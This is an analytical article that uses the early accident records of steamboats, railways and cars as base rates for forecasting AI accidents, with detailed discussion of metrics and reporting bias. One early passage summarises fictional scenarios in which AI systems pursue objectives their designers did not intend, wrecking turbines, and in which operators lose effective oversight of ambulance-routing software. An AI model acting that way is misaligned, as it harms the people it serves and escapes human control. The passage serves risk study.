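# Early safety records of new technologies as base rates for AI accidents

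## What is an accident rate, and how far can old ones be trusted?

Steamboats, railways, cars, aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and rockets all killed people in their first decades. Most later became safer per mile, flight or year of operation, though at very different speeds. The accident record of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is too short to show on its own how often they will fail in ten or twenty years or how much harm they will do. Forecasters with a short record usually use a longer one from elsewhere, which is why these histories interest people who study AI.

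Aviation is a common source of comparisons. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, the air-safety researcher James Higgins (2025) likens today's AI industry to the early, much more dangerous years of flying. Aircraft makers then learned from crashes. For example, after pilots crashed because they forgot to lower the landing gear, the industry fitted warning systems. Much later, airlines began to pool their data and look for warning signs of crashes. Higgins says AI companies still work on safety separately and mostly react to failures, and he would like them to form a joint body like the one US aviation set up in 1997. He compares the two industries' safety practices but not their accident rates, giving the risk of dying on a US airline as less than 1 in 98 million and no rate for AI.

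A gloomier comparison dates from before chatbots came into wide use. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, sorted AI failures into three kinds:

- Robustness failures, in which abnormal or unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. Their example is a skin-cancer app, trained mainly on northern European data, that misses cancers on dark skin.
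- Specification failures, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. Power-station software chases profit through a heatwave and wrecks the turbines, because its algorithm takes no account of wear.
- Assurance failures, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Dispatchers watch software send every ambulance to a few hospitals and do nothing, because its odd decisions had turned out well before.

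These scenarios are fictional, though Arnold and Toner modelled most of them on real incidents. They took the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, which look predictable and preventable in hindsight, from older technologies, along with the Boeing 737 MAX, which contained no machine learning but showed how rushing to compete can lead to accidents. They argued that AI might cause more accidents than shuttles or reactors did because it will be present throughout society and even expert users come to trust it without checking. They also pointed to common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail together, as when every car in a fleet runs the same flawed image-recognition software.

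Others draw on a wider range of industries. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, for example, looks to the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries for lessons. A reference class is the set of past cases used to make a forecast, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. The choice of reference class can greatly change the forecast. A forecaster who puts AI in a class with early aircraft will probably expect frequent accidents and steady learning, while one who puts it with reactors will expect long quiet periods and occasional disasters.

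### Counts, rates and learning curves

Exposure is the amount of use in which an accident could happen, such as miles, flights or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The accident rate is then

accident rate = accidents (or deaths) ÷ exposure in the same period.

Severity is the harm that one accident does, and it is separate from the accident rate. Routine accidents, such as minor crashes and workers' injuries, are frequent and do limited harm. A catastrophic accident is rare but does more harm than many routine ones together.

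Suppose a new kind of ferry has 20 accidents in 1 million passenger trips in its first year, and 40 accidents in 4 million trips in its sixth. The number of accidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 20 per million trips to 10. Something similar happened on American roads in the 1960s. According to BTS, the statistics bureau of the US Department of Transportation, the death rate fell from 5.1 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1960 to 4.7 in 1970, but driving grew from 719 billion miles to 1,110 billion, so deaths rose by about 40%. Both measures are useful, because the rate shows how dangerous the technology is for a given amount of use, while the count shows the total harm to society.

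A learning curve describes how an accident rate falls as experience accumulates. One measure of its speed is the halving time, the number of years in which the rate falls by half, which is five years for the ferries. For world air travel, the chance of dying on a journey drops by about 7% a year, according to the statistician Arnold Barnett, quoted in MIT News's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. That gives a halving time of about ten years. Another measure, the learning exponent b, uses cumulative exposure instead of years. The rate is assumed to be proportional to cumulative exposure raised to the power −b, so at b = 0.5, quadrupling cumulative exposure halves the rate. Two technologies with the same b will have different halving times if one spreads faster, which is relevant to AI.

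### Per mile, per flight or per passenger

An accident rate depends on its denominator. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, calculates three rates from the 42,789 road deaths of 2024: 1.30 per 100 million vehicle-miles, 1.44 per 10,000 registered vehicles and 12.60 per 100,000 people. If Americans drove more at the same risk per mile, deaths per person would rise but deaths per mile would not.

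In aviation, the choice of safety metric can change the direction of the trend. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) compared nine metrics then in use. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency arose, and the 15 flights were on average slightly shorter than a typical flight (626 miles against about 750). Risk therefore comes from taking off and landing, and depends hardly at all on distance. A journey from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is roughly three times as risky as the nonstop flight, though the miles are nearly the same. A rate per mile does not reflect this difference, and an airline could lower its rate just by flying longer routes.

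The numerators have their own troubles. A count of fatal accidents gives the same weight to a crash that kills 1 passenger in 300 as to one that kills all 300, so better fire protection, which lets more people survive, may leave no trace in it. Barnett preferred the death risk per randomly chosen flight, or Q:

Q = (f₁ + f₂ + … ) ÷ N,

where N is the number of flights and each f is the share of passengers who died in one of the accidents. A crash with no survivors adds 1 to the sum, however full the aircraft was; a crash that kills 15 of 250 adds 0.06.

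He then computed the year-to-year correlation between Q and each of the other metrics for US carriers from 1987 to 2006. A correlation of 1 means the two metrics moved exactly together, 0 means they had no relation, and −1 means they moved in exactly opposite directions.

| Metric | What it rewards or hides | Correlation with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per passenger-mile | Rewards long flights | 0.57 |
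| Deaths per passenger carried | Shifts with how full the crashed aircraft was | 0.56 |
| Hull losses per departure | Counts wrecked aircraft, whatever became of the people | 0.56 |
| Deaths per citizen per year | Looks good wherever few people fly | 0.53 |
| Fatal accidents per departure | Hides the share of passengers who survive | 0.41 |
| Fatal accidents per flight hour | Hides survival and rewards long flights | 0.35 |
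| All accidents per flight hour | Consists mostly of accidents without deaths; rewards long flights | −0.13 |
| All accidents per departure | Consists mostly of accidents without deaths | −0.18 |
| Death risk per random flight (Q) | Leaves out how many people were aboard | 1 |

The two small negative correlations may well be noise, because they rest on only twenty annual values with few fatal crashes among them. Barnett's other evidence is stronger. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers on board fell by a factor of eight. Anyone who judged danger by the total number of accidents would have wrongly concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

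Barnett later changed his preferred measure. In 2007 he praised the clarity of deaths per boarding but faulted its use of raw deaths. By 2020 he favoured it. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) quotes his reason, that "it literally reflects the fraction of passengers who perished during air journeys." So even for aircraft, where the data are excellent, one expert has defended two different measures. Both are consistent with his reason for distrusting miles, which is that exposure should be measured in whatever the danger actually grows with.

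### How old statistics bend a learning curve

Early records add errors that no choice of metric can cure. It helps to write them as a product:

recorded rate = true rate × reporting share × (true exposure ÷ assumed exposure).

The reporting share is the fraction of accidents that reach the statistics, and underreporting is the fraction left out. A constant error shifts the whole learning curve up or down without changing its slope. Learning looks faster or slower than it was only if the error changes over time, as it usually does in a new technology.

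Exposure is often the least reliable number, because someone had to reconstruct it. The official American road series, the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), lists 8,000 registered vehicles and 100 million miles of travel in 1900, or 12,500 miles per vehicle. For 1903 the average is about 14,000. But in 1936, the first year in *Annual Vehicle Distance Traveled in Miles and Related Data, 1936* (1997), the average passenger car travelled only 8,633 miles. It is hard to believe that motorists drove some 60% further in 1903. If the early mileage is too high, the early death rate is too low and safety improved faster than the series shows. At the 1936 mileage per car, the 1900 rate would be about 52 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 36. If instead the registers missed vehicles, the rate per mile may be sound, but the rate per vehicle starts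 too high and exaggerates the later improvement.

The time limit for counting a road death has lengthened in France and shortened in Great Britain. For 1924 to 1938, the French road-safety observatory, ONISR, has figures only for deaths at the scene. Later counts included people who died within 6 days, and since 2005 the limit has been 30 days. The first change could have added many deaths, since ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, finds that just over half of the road deaths in its data occur at the site of the collision. Each extension adds deaths to the later years and so flattens the learning curve. Before 1954, Great Britain counted deaths within about two months of a collision, but it now counts only those within 30 days, according to its official guidance, *Road casualty statistics*. This change makes the curve steeper.

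Statisticians can partly correct for such breaks. BTS has adjusted American road deaths before 1975 to the 30-day rule, and ONISR multiplies its old 6-day counts by a coefficient. For the year 2000, ONISR's *Annual Road Safety Reports from 2000 to 2009* converts 7,643 deaths to 8,170, an increase of 6.9%, although the same page gives the coefficient as 1.059 and ONISR's long series uses 1.057. This discrepancy of about 1% hardly matters over decades of large change, but a small difference can matter a lot near a threshold. In *Question écrite n° 98944*, the French deputy Bruno Bourg-Broc challenged the government's announcement that road deaths had dropped below 5,000 in 2005. The toll was 4,975 when counting deaths within 6 days of the crash, and 5,318 within 30 days.

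Joining two sources that count deaths differently can produce an apparent change in the accident rate when nothing has changed on the road. According to the National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*, the Council includes deaths up to a year after the crash and on private ground, while the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, counts only deaths within 30 days of crashes on public roads. The federal count therefore omits 800 to 1,000 later deaths a year and another 900 to 1,900 in places such as driveways and car parks. The Council's descriptions of its own time limit also differ, since its *NSC Estimates Over 44,000 Traffic Deaths in 2024* gives the limit as 100 days.

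Deaths, however, are recorded better than less serious outcomes. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, reports that European countries fail to register an estimated 1 to 2% of road deaths. In the Netherlands, which checks more thoroughly, the police miss about 15%, so the low European figure may partly reflect weaker checking. Dutch police register only about 30% of serious road injuries, compared with roughly 70% across Europe on an older estimate. Around the Mediterranean, WHO (2019) found that the road deaths countries reported differed from its own estimates by 13% to 207%, partly because definitions differ. When minor accidents go unrecorded, a new technology seems to have few accidents, most of them serious. As recording improves, the recorded accident rate falls more slowly than the true rate, or even rises, and average recorded severity falls even if actual severity does not.

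A disaster can speed up the rise in the share of accidents that gets recorded, because it may bring in investigators, compulsory reporting and a more attentive public. Suppose a technology has 10 accidents per million uses and one in five is recorded, giving a recorded rate of 2. After a disaster, new precautions cut the true rate to 8, and new rules raise the share recorded to three in five. The recorded rate more than doubles, to 4.8, even though the true rate has fallen by a fifth. Higgins notes that people may hesitate to report problems without a guarantee of anonymity, and if staff report less, the recorded rate can fall just as it would if they had learned to prevent accidents.

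### What a record must supply

An old record can serve as a base rate for AI only if it counts events comparable with the AI accident in question. Death within 30 days of a crash is an easy measure to apply to driverless cars, which use the same roads as other cars. It is a poor fit for an arrest after a false face match, one of the real cases that Arnold and Toner cite. Of the failure types they describe, robustness failures have a long history in reliability engineering, which deals with sensors that fail and plants that meet unusual conditions. Specification failures have fewer obvious precedents among boilers and airframes, because these machines don't act on objectives that they could misinterpret.

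The record must also measure exposure in a unit that tracks the danger and has a counterpart in AI. Miles work for driverless cars. For a chatbot, the unit might be queries, users, hours or completed tasks, and Barnett's jet example suggests that these could give different trends.

Finally, the analyst has to know the reporting share, the fraction of accidents that reach the record. The share can be low if it is known. If 30% of accidents are recorded every year, dividing the recorded rate by 0.3 gives the true rate. But if the share is 90% now and may have been 45% a decade earlier, the true rate could have halved while the recorded rate stayed the same. Estimating the share usually takes a second, independent count of the same events, such as death certificates to compare with police files. That will be difficult for AI incident databases, because a wrong answer that nobody noticed leaves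 no evidence for a second count.

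## How dangerous were early steamboats and railways?

The accident record of American steamboats is one of the earliest with a usable measure of exposure. Historians have counted the boiler explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries (the "Western rivers") and estimated how far people travelled there. Comparable death rates for railways begin only decades after the first lines opened, but they separate passengers from workers.

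### Why boilers burst

A typical Western steamboat of the 1840s had up to seven boilers, each a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long with walls a quarter of an inch thick. The water inside kept the iron from overheating. If the water level dropped too far, the fire softened the metal that was no longer covered, which could then tear at a pressure it normally withstood. When it tore, the pressure fell suddenly, much of the remaining hot water flashed into steam, and the boiler exploded.

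History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* notes that river water also left mineral deposits. This scale kept the water off the iron, so a plate could overheat even in a full boiler. A safety valve was supposed to release steam above a set pressure, but a blocked one could not, and many operators ignored their valves or let them decay. Even a sound valve gave little protection once overheating had softened the metal, because the boiler could then burst at its ordinary working pressure.

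Steamboat owners had good reasons to run their boilers close to the limit. Higher pressure gave more power, and keeping steam up at a landing saved the time needed to raise it again. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that keeping steam up was dangerous because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft. When the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too, while the fires kept boiling the water away. As a result, the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks. There were few well-attested cases of racing, though the public often blamed it for explosions. Engineers sometimes served apprenticeships of only three months, and accidents cost owners little in court, since few victims sued and many owners could not have paid.

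### Deaths on the Western rivers

The historian Louis Hunter estimated in 1949 that steamboat explosions killed some 3,270 people in the whole United States between 1816 and 1848. Yearly figures start only in 1825 and cover only the Western rivers. Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' rates by their estimates of travel, for passengers and crew together, gives these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per explosion |
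|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 0.45 | 196 | 5 |
| 1830–39 | about 85 | about 980 | 3.8 | about 255 | 12 |
| 1840–49 | 102 | 839 | 10.7 | 78 | 8 |
| 1850–52 | 42 | 644 | 5.5 | 118 | 15 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 | 12 |

The figures for the 1830s are approximate because the printed mileage for 1830 is the same as for 1828, probably because of a copying error. About 149 million person-miles for 1830 would fit both the neighbouring years and the published rates.

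The explosion counts seem more reliable than the death counts. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 exploded boats on Western waters over three decades and 45 elsewhere, roughly in line with the yearly figures. For deaths, however, the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act, while Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only 238 deaths on the Western rivers in all of 1852. Explosions in other waters may explain part of the gap.

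Langlois and colleagues concluded that boilers had grown steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. But if boilers mostly burst at docks, the danger probably grew with the number of landings more than with miles, much as it does for aircraft. Fuller boats also lower the rate per person-mile, even if each boiler is as likely to burst as before, and by 1860 each ton of shipping produced about three times as many person-miles as in 1825. Explosions per person-mile fell by about four-fifths between 1825–29 and 1850–52, but explosions per ton of shipping in service fell only by half. The per-ton figure understates the improvement, because boats came to run faster and on more days a year, so the true improvement probably lies between the two.

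### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The federal government paid for research before it regulated steamboats. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the Treasury then gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, some of which involved blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, although many people had expected a violent surge. Few men on the rivers heard of these findings. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and the government did not publish a study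 with long extracts from it until 1849, when it printed 10,000 copies.

Congress was slow to legislate. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, attributes the delay to owners' opposition, disagreement about what caused explosions, and doubts about Congress's constitutional power to interfere with private property. The Moselle disaster near Cincinnati, which killed 151 people in April 1838, prompted Congress to pass the first law. It required two boiler inspections a year but set no criteria for them. Inspectors' only pay for the work was $5 a visit from the owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

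The 1852 Act was much stronger. It created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure, which could reveal weak iron without an explosion. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes at any time. The Act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required an adequate supply of feed water, iron plate stamped with its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it. The rules did not cover some vessels, including foreign ships, as a correspondent pointed out in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*.

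Deaths per person-mile from steamboat explosions on the Western rivers fell after the laws of 1838 and 1852. Explosions killed 437 people in the five years before 1838 (220 per billion person-miles) and 316 in the five years after it (81 per billion). They killed 1,191 people in the eight years up to and including 1852 (99 per billion) and 578 in the next eight (28 per billion), although travel grew by about 70% between those two periods.

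The standard account, John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), describes how an unregulated industry failed and federal regulation gradually succeeded. Langlois and colleagues tested this account with a regression that controlled for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They found no significant effect from the 1838 Act, but the 1852 Act was associated with about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile and 83% fewer deaths. Their projection of the earlier trend implied about 130 explosions in 1853–60, compared with the actual 47. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice it by 1860, so on their model the law mostly brought forward an improvement that was already coming.

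Their results support Burke on the 1852 Act, but they reject his claim that the system was out of control before it. Their own figures give that claim some support. Deaths per billion person-miles rose from 71 in 1840–44 to 83 in 1845–49 and 118 in 1850–52. Explosions became slightly rarer per person-mile over those years, but the average explosion killed twice as many people, perhaps because boats had grown larger and fuller. The law's effect is also hard to isolate, because shortly before 1852 many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers even at a dock, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron in the boiler ends. According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), the Act itself reformed the engineers, the equipment and the administration together. The timing does suggest that the Act mattered, since they found no break in the regression when they tested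 1848 or 1850 instead.

The Sultana still exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865. According to Design World, the overloaded boat swayed from side to side, and water that was already too low in the boilers splashed against hot spots on the walls, causing surges of pressure that weakened the walls further. The 1852 Act was more than twelve years old by then, although Design World says that no uniform rules existed. More likely, the rules failed to prevent the explosion because a yearly test showed only that a boiler was sound on the day, and could not control how heavily the officers loaded the boat or how much water the engineer kept in the boilers months later. An article quoted in the forum thread *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852* says that the death toll probably exceeded the Titanic's, which was about 1,500. If so, the Sultana killed more than twice as many people as all the explosions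 on the Western rivers from 1853 to 1860. The accident rate had fallen a long way, but it was a poor guide to how bad the worst accident could be.

### British railways

Britain began inspecting railways early, but at first only before they opened. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), the Board of Trade, a government department, appointed its first inspector in 1840 and could postpone the opening of an unsafe line from 1842. Inspectors gained formal powers to investigate train accidents in 1871, but not accidents to staff until 1900.

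In their reports, they pressed for three main safeguards. Block signalling divides a line into sections and lets only one train at a time into each. Interlocking connects the signals to each other and to the points, the movable rails that switch a train between tracks, so that a signaller cannot set up conflicting routes. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) describes interlocking as an early protection against human error, because it makes the error impossible rather than just forbidding it. Continuous brakes act on every carriage at once, and automatic ones also come on if the train breaks apart.

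On 12 June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages to take the train up in two parts. The train's continuous brakes were not automatic, so they stopped working on the detached carriages, which ran back down the hill and hit the following train. About 80 people died. The railway had separated trains by a time interval, which gave no protection if a train stopped or rolled backwards. Within months Parliament made block signalling, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes compulsory for passenger traffic, though many lines already had some of them.

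Railway passengers became much safer. The risk of being killed fell from one in 17.9 million passengers in 1877–81 to one in 75.6 million in 1897–1901, according to figures from a 1903 magazine article reproduced in *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024). This is equivalent to the risk halving about every ten years. Because the figures cover only one period before the 1889 Act and one after it, we can't tell from them how much of the fall the Act caused.

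The improvement seems to have slowed after that. In 1934, according to the newspaper report *Safe Railways*, train accidents killed one passenger in 96 million, which is not much better than the figure for 1900 if the two counts use the same definition. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, found that the rate of fatal train accidents fell by 7.4% a year between 1967 and 2019, again a halving time of nearly ten years. A learning curve fitted only to the late Victorian decades would not have predicted the long slowdown between these two periods.

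### American railways

The 1903 article put the risk to American passengers at close to eight times the British level, though American journeys were often longer, so the gap per mile was probably smaller. Workers faced greater danger than passengers. American lines carried mostly freight, and they economised on track and signals because traffic was light and wages were high. A man joining two freight cars with a link-and-pin coupler stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into its socket and dropped in a pin. Brakemen stopped the train by walking along the roofs and turning the brakes by hand.

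Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, compares deaths per 1,000 workers a year in the two countries:

| Group and cause | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway workers, all causes | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| American railway workers, all causes | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
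| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |

Railways began fitting automatic couplers and air brakes to freight cars after 1888, partly because the equipment raised productivity. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 made both compulsory, and by 1900 they were widespread. Coupling deaths fell by 55% between 1889 and 1901, almost to the British level, and braking deaths fell by 38%. The overall death rate for trainmen fell by only 14%, because deaths from all other causes rose from 3.5 to 4.5 per 1,000. Aldrich describes the fall in risk to trainmen as dramatic, which is true only of the two dangers the Act addressed.

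Total railway deaths kept growing, from 9,840 in the year to June 1903 (Chest of Books, *Railway Accidents*) to nearly 12,000 in 1907 (Aldrich 2010, *Death Rode the Rails*). Injury counts are a poor guide for comparing countries. Britain counted any injury that disabled a railway worker for one day, while Germany required fourteen days, according to a British minister (Hansard 1914).

### How long before the rates fell

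Steamboats reached the Western rivers in 1811. Deaths per person-mile fell around 1839, 28 years later, but rose slowly again during the 1840s. They fell lastingly only in 1853, 42 years after steamboats arrived.

Locomotives first pulled passenger trains in Britain in 1825. Passengers were certainly safer by about 1900, but the comparison starts more than fifty years after that first line opened, so the improvement may have begun much earlier. The death rate among British railway workers was falling by the early 1890s, some 65 years after the line opened. It had probably begun to fall earlier, because the number killed dropped from 788 in 1874 to 734 in 1887 while the network was growing. The death rate among American railway workers took the longest to fall, about 80 years, with a steady decline beginning after 1910. Aldrich credits the wider turn towards safety at work mainly to new liability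 and compensation laws, which raised the cost of a railwayman's death to his employer from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

Experience built up faster in the later years. People travelled about as many miles on the Western rivers in the eight years from 1853 to 1860 as in the previous 28 years combined.

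## How quickly did driving become safer?

The record for cars is more complete than the one for steamboats or early railways, because the American figures give deaths and miles driven for every year since 1900. Cain's *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates*, a table in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, covers the years to 1995, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) continues the series to 2024. The heading of Cain's table gives the rate per 1 million vehicle-miles, but the numbers only fit a rate per 100 million, since the table has 36 deaths in 100 million miles for 1900 and a rate of 36.00.

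The table below uses FHWA's figures. The last row adds the 2025 estimate from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

| Year | Deaths | Vehicle-miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 0.1 | 36.00 | |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.33 | rate rose |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 | 13 years |
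| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 | 13 years |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 | 19 years |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 719 | 5.06 | 19 years |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 1,527 | 3.35 | 34 years |
| 1995 | 41,817 | 2,423 | 1.73 | 16 years |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 | 28 years |
| 2025 | 36,640 | about 3,324 | 1.10 | rate rose slightly |

Between 1921 and 1995 the rate fell to about a fourteenth of its starting level. It halved 3.8 times in 74 years, or about once every 20 years, which is roughly twice as long as the halving time for British railway passengers in the late nineteenth century. Extending the period to 2025 raises the halving time to about 23 years, because the rate has not fallen overall since 2014.

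The same series gives a learning exponent, b, of about 0.49, which means that the rate roughly halved each time cumulative mileage quadrupled. The rate fell fourteenfold while the total distance Americans had driven rose about 213-fold, from about 0.31 trillion miles by the end of 1921 to about 66 trillion by the end of 1995. This calculation uses only the two end points, and b was 0.38 from 1921 to 1950 and 0.65 from 1950 to 1995.

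Someone in 1950 who knew exactly how far Americans would drive by 1995 and extrapolated the earlier exponent would have predicted a rate of 3.1 for 1995, nearly twice the actual 1.73. Extrapolating the earlier halving time of about 17 years would have given 1.1, which is much too low. In 1950, both methods fit the past equally well.

### The latest figures

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates that road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025. Its press release calls the total a record low, but the Federal Highway Administration lists fewer deaths in eight of the years since 2009. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) instead reports that deaths have returned to their 2019 level and that the fatality rate is the second lowest since the agency's records began in 1975. To two decimal places, the 2025 rate equals those of 2011 and 2013.

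The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* gives 18,460 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.12 per 100 million miles, while NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750, or 1.02. The Council's count is higher because it includes deaths more than 30 days after the crash and deaths off public roads. By the Council's ranges, these two differences account for 1,700 to 2,900 deaths a year. But for 2023, the Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 44,762 deaths, which is 3,861 more than the 40,901 given by FHWA, which also stops counting at 30 days. Either the ranges are out of date or the counts differ in some other way too.

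Placing the Council's rate of 1.12 for early 2026 after NHTSA's 1.10 for 2025 would show a rise, although both organisations report a fall. Half-year rates are also a poor guide to full-year rates. NHTSA's rate was 1.05 for the first half of 2025 but 1.10 for the whole year, so a rate of 1.02 for half of 2026 does not yet beat the full-year record low of 1.08.

The Council estimates that deaths fell by 2%, which is smaller than the error in its first estimate for the same months of 2024, which was 3.1% too high. NHTSA's separate estimate of a 2.5% fall makes a real decline more likely.

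### Did driving become more dangerous before 1909?

The published rate fell from 36.00 in 1900 to 22.93 in 1904, then almost doubled to 45.33 in 1909. But the National Safety Council dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923, so the mileages for earlier years must be later reconstructions.

The US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003) gives the average miles per vehicle behind the series. The average is 13,973 in 1903, the highest in any year up to 2001. By 1909 it has dropped to 8,301, and in 1920 it reaches 5,152, the lowest in the whole table. One way to test the peak is to give every vehicle the 1909 mileage and recalculate the death rate:

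| Year | Assumed miles per vehicle | Deaths per 100,000 vehicles | Published deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles at 8,301 miles per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 12,500 | 450 | 36.0 | 54.2 |
| 1903 | 13,973 | 355 | 25.4 | 42.8 |
| 1906 | 11,471 | 313 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| 1907 | 10,056 | 406 | 40.4 | 48.9 |
| 1909 | 8,301 | 376 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| 1915 | 7,840 | 272 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
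| 1920 | 5,152 | 132 | 25.5 | 15.8 |

With constant mileage, the rate in 1909 is only 6% higher than in 1903, compared with 78% higher in the published series. The highest rate is now in 1900, but it is based on just 36 deaths. The rate still jumps in 1907, when deaths rose by 72% and registered vehicles by 32%. Driving may have become more dangerous that year, but better recording of deaths could also have caused such a sudden change.

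The published peak could still be right if the early registers missed many vehicles. For cars to have averaged 8,301 miles in 1903, the registers would have had to miss about 41% of them that year and none in 1909, which is possible because registration was new. The rate was probably high in 1909, but the evidence doesn't show whether it had risen.

Doubts about mileage also affect the figures for the next three decades. Deaths per vehicle were almost the same in 1937 as in 1921, at about 126 per 100,000, while deaths per mile fell by 42%. The improvement per mile therefore comes entirely from the rise in estimated travel per vehicle, from 5,244 miles a year to 8,986. If the 1921 estimate is too low, the series overstates how quickly driving became safer between the wars.

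The sources differ even for 1923, for which FHWA gives 21.02 deaths per 100 million miles and the Council gives 18.65. The Council defines road deaths more broadly, which should make its rate higher, so its lower rate probably comes from a larger estimate of mileage. From 1923 to 2023, the death rate halved on average about every 25 years by FHWA's figures and every 27 years by the Council's.

These doubts change the estimate of about 20 years up to 1995 only a little. Starting in 1937, which leaves out the most doubtful mileages, gives 19 years. FHWA's switch in 1976 to counting only deaths within 30 days of the crash matters even less. For 1975, the last year before the switch, FHWA lists 45,500 deaths, and the 30-day count is 44,525, about 2% lower.

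### The setbacks of the 1960s and 2020

The death rate rose again in the 1960s, from 4.92 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. Travel grew by 26%, while deaths grew by 40%, from 36,285 to 50,894. Deaths also rose by 13% per registered vehicle and 23% per licensed driver, so the increase does not depend on the mileage estimates. The rate did not drop below its 1961 level until 1970.

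The setback around 2020 was sharper. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), travel fell by 11% between 2019 and 2020, but deaths rose from 36,355 to 39,007. The death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34, and then to 1.38 in 2021, when 43,230 people died. The rate did not return to its 2019 level until 2025.

The cars on the road could hardly have become a fifth more dangerous in one year, so most of the rise probably came from how people drove or who was driving. Seat-belt figures support this. Among drivers killed in passenger vehicles, the number wearing belts fell from 8,304 in 2019 to 8,044 in 2020, while the number not wearing them rose from 7,038 to 8,290. The number whose belt use was unknown rose by 390, but even if all of them had worn belts in both years, deaths without belts would still have grown much faster than deaths with them.

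Progress had stalled before 2020, and people outside cars fared worst. Between 2014 and 2024, deaths among people in passenger vehicles rose by 8%, while travel grew by 9%. Pedestrian deaths rose by 44% and motorcyclist deaths by 36%. Deaths per vehicle-mile therefore hardly changed for people in cars but rose by about a third for pedestrians. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, much as death rates for railway passengers don't measure the risk to the men who coupled freight cars.

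### More deaths at a lower rate

Annual deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972, even though deaths per mile had fallen by 82% since 1921, because Americans were driving 23 times as far. The trend also depends on whether deaths are measured per mile or per resident. In the next table, the population for the first three years is calculated by dividing the Census Bureau's number of cars by its number of cars per 1,000 people. The resident rates for 1995 and 2024 come from IIHS.

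| Year | Deaths | Per 100 million miles | Per 100,000 vehicles | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 | 126 | 12.2 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 | 126 | 29.4 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 | 47 | 26.6 |
| 1995 | 41,817 | 1.73 | 21 | 15.9 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 | 13 | 11.5 |

Road deaths per resident more than doubled between 1921 and their peak in 1937. The Council's own count also peaked that year, at 30.8 per 100,000. By 2024, deaths per resident were only slightly below the 1921 level, even though deaths per mile had fallen by 95%, because vehicle travel per resident had grown from about 500 miles a year to 9,700.

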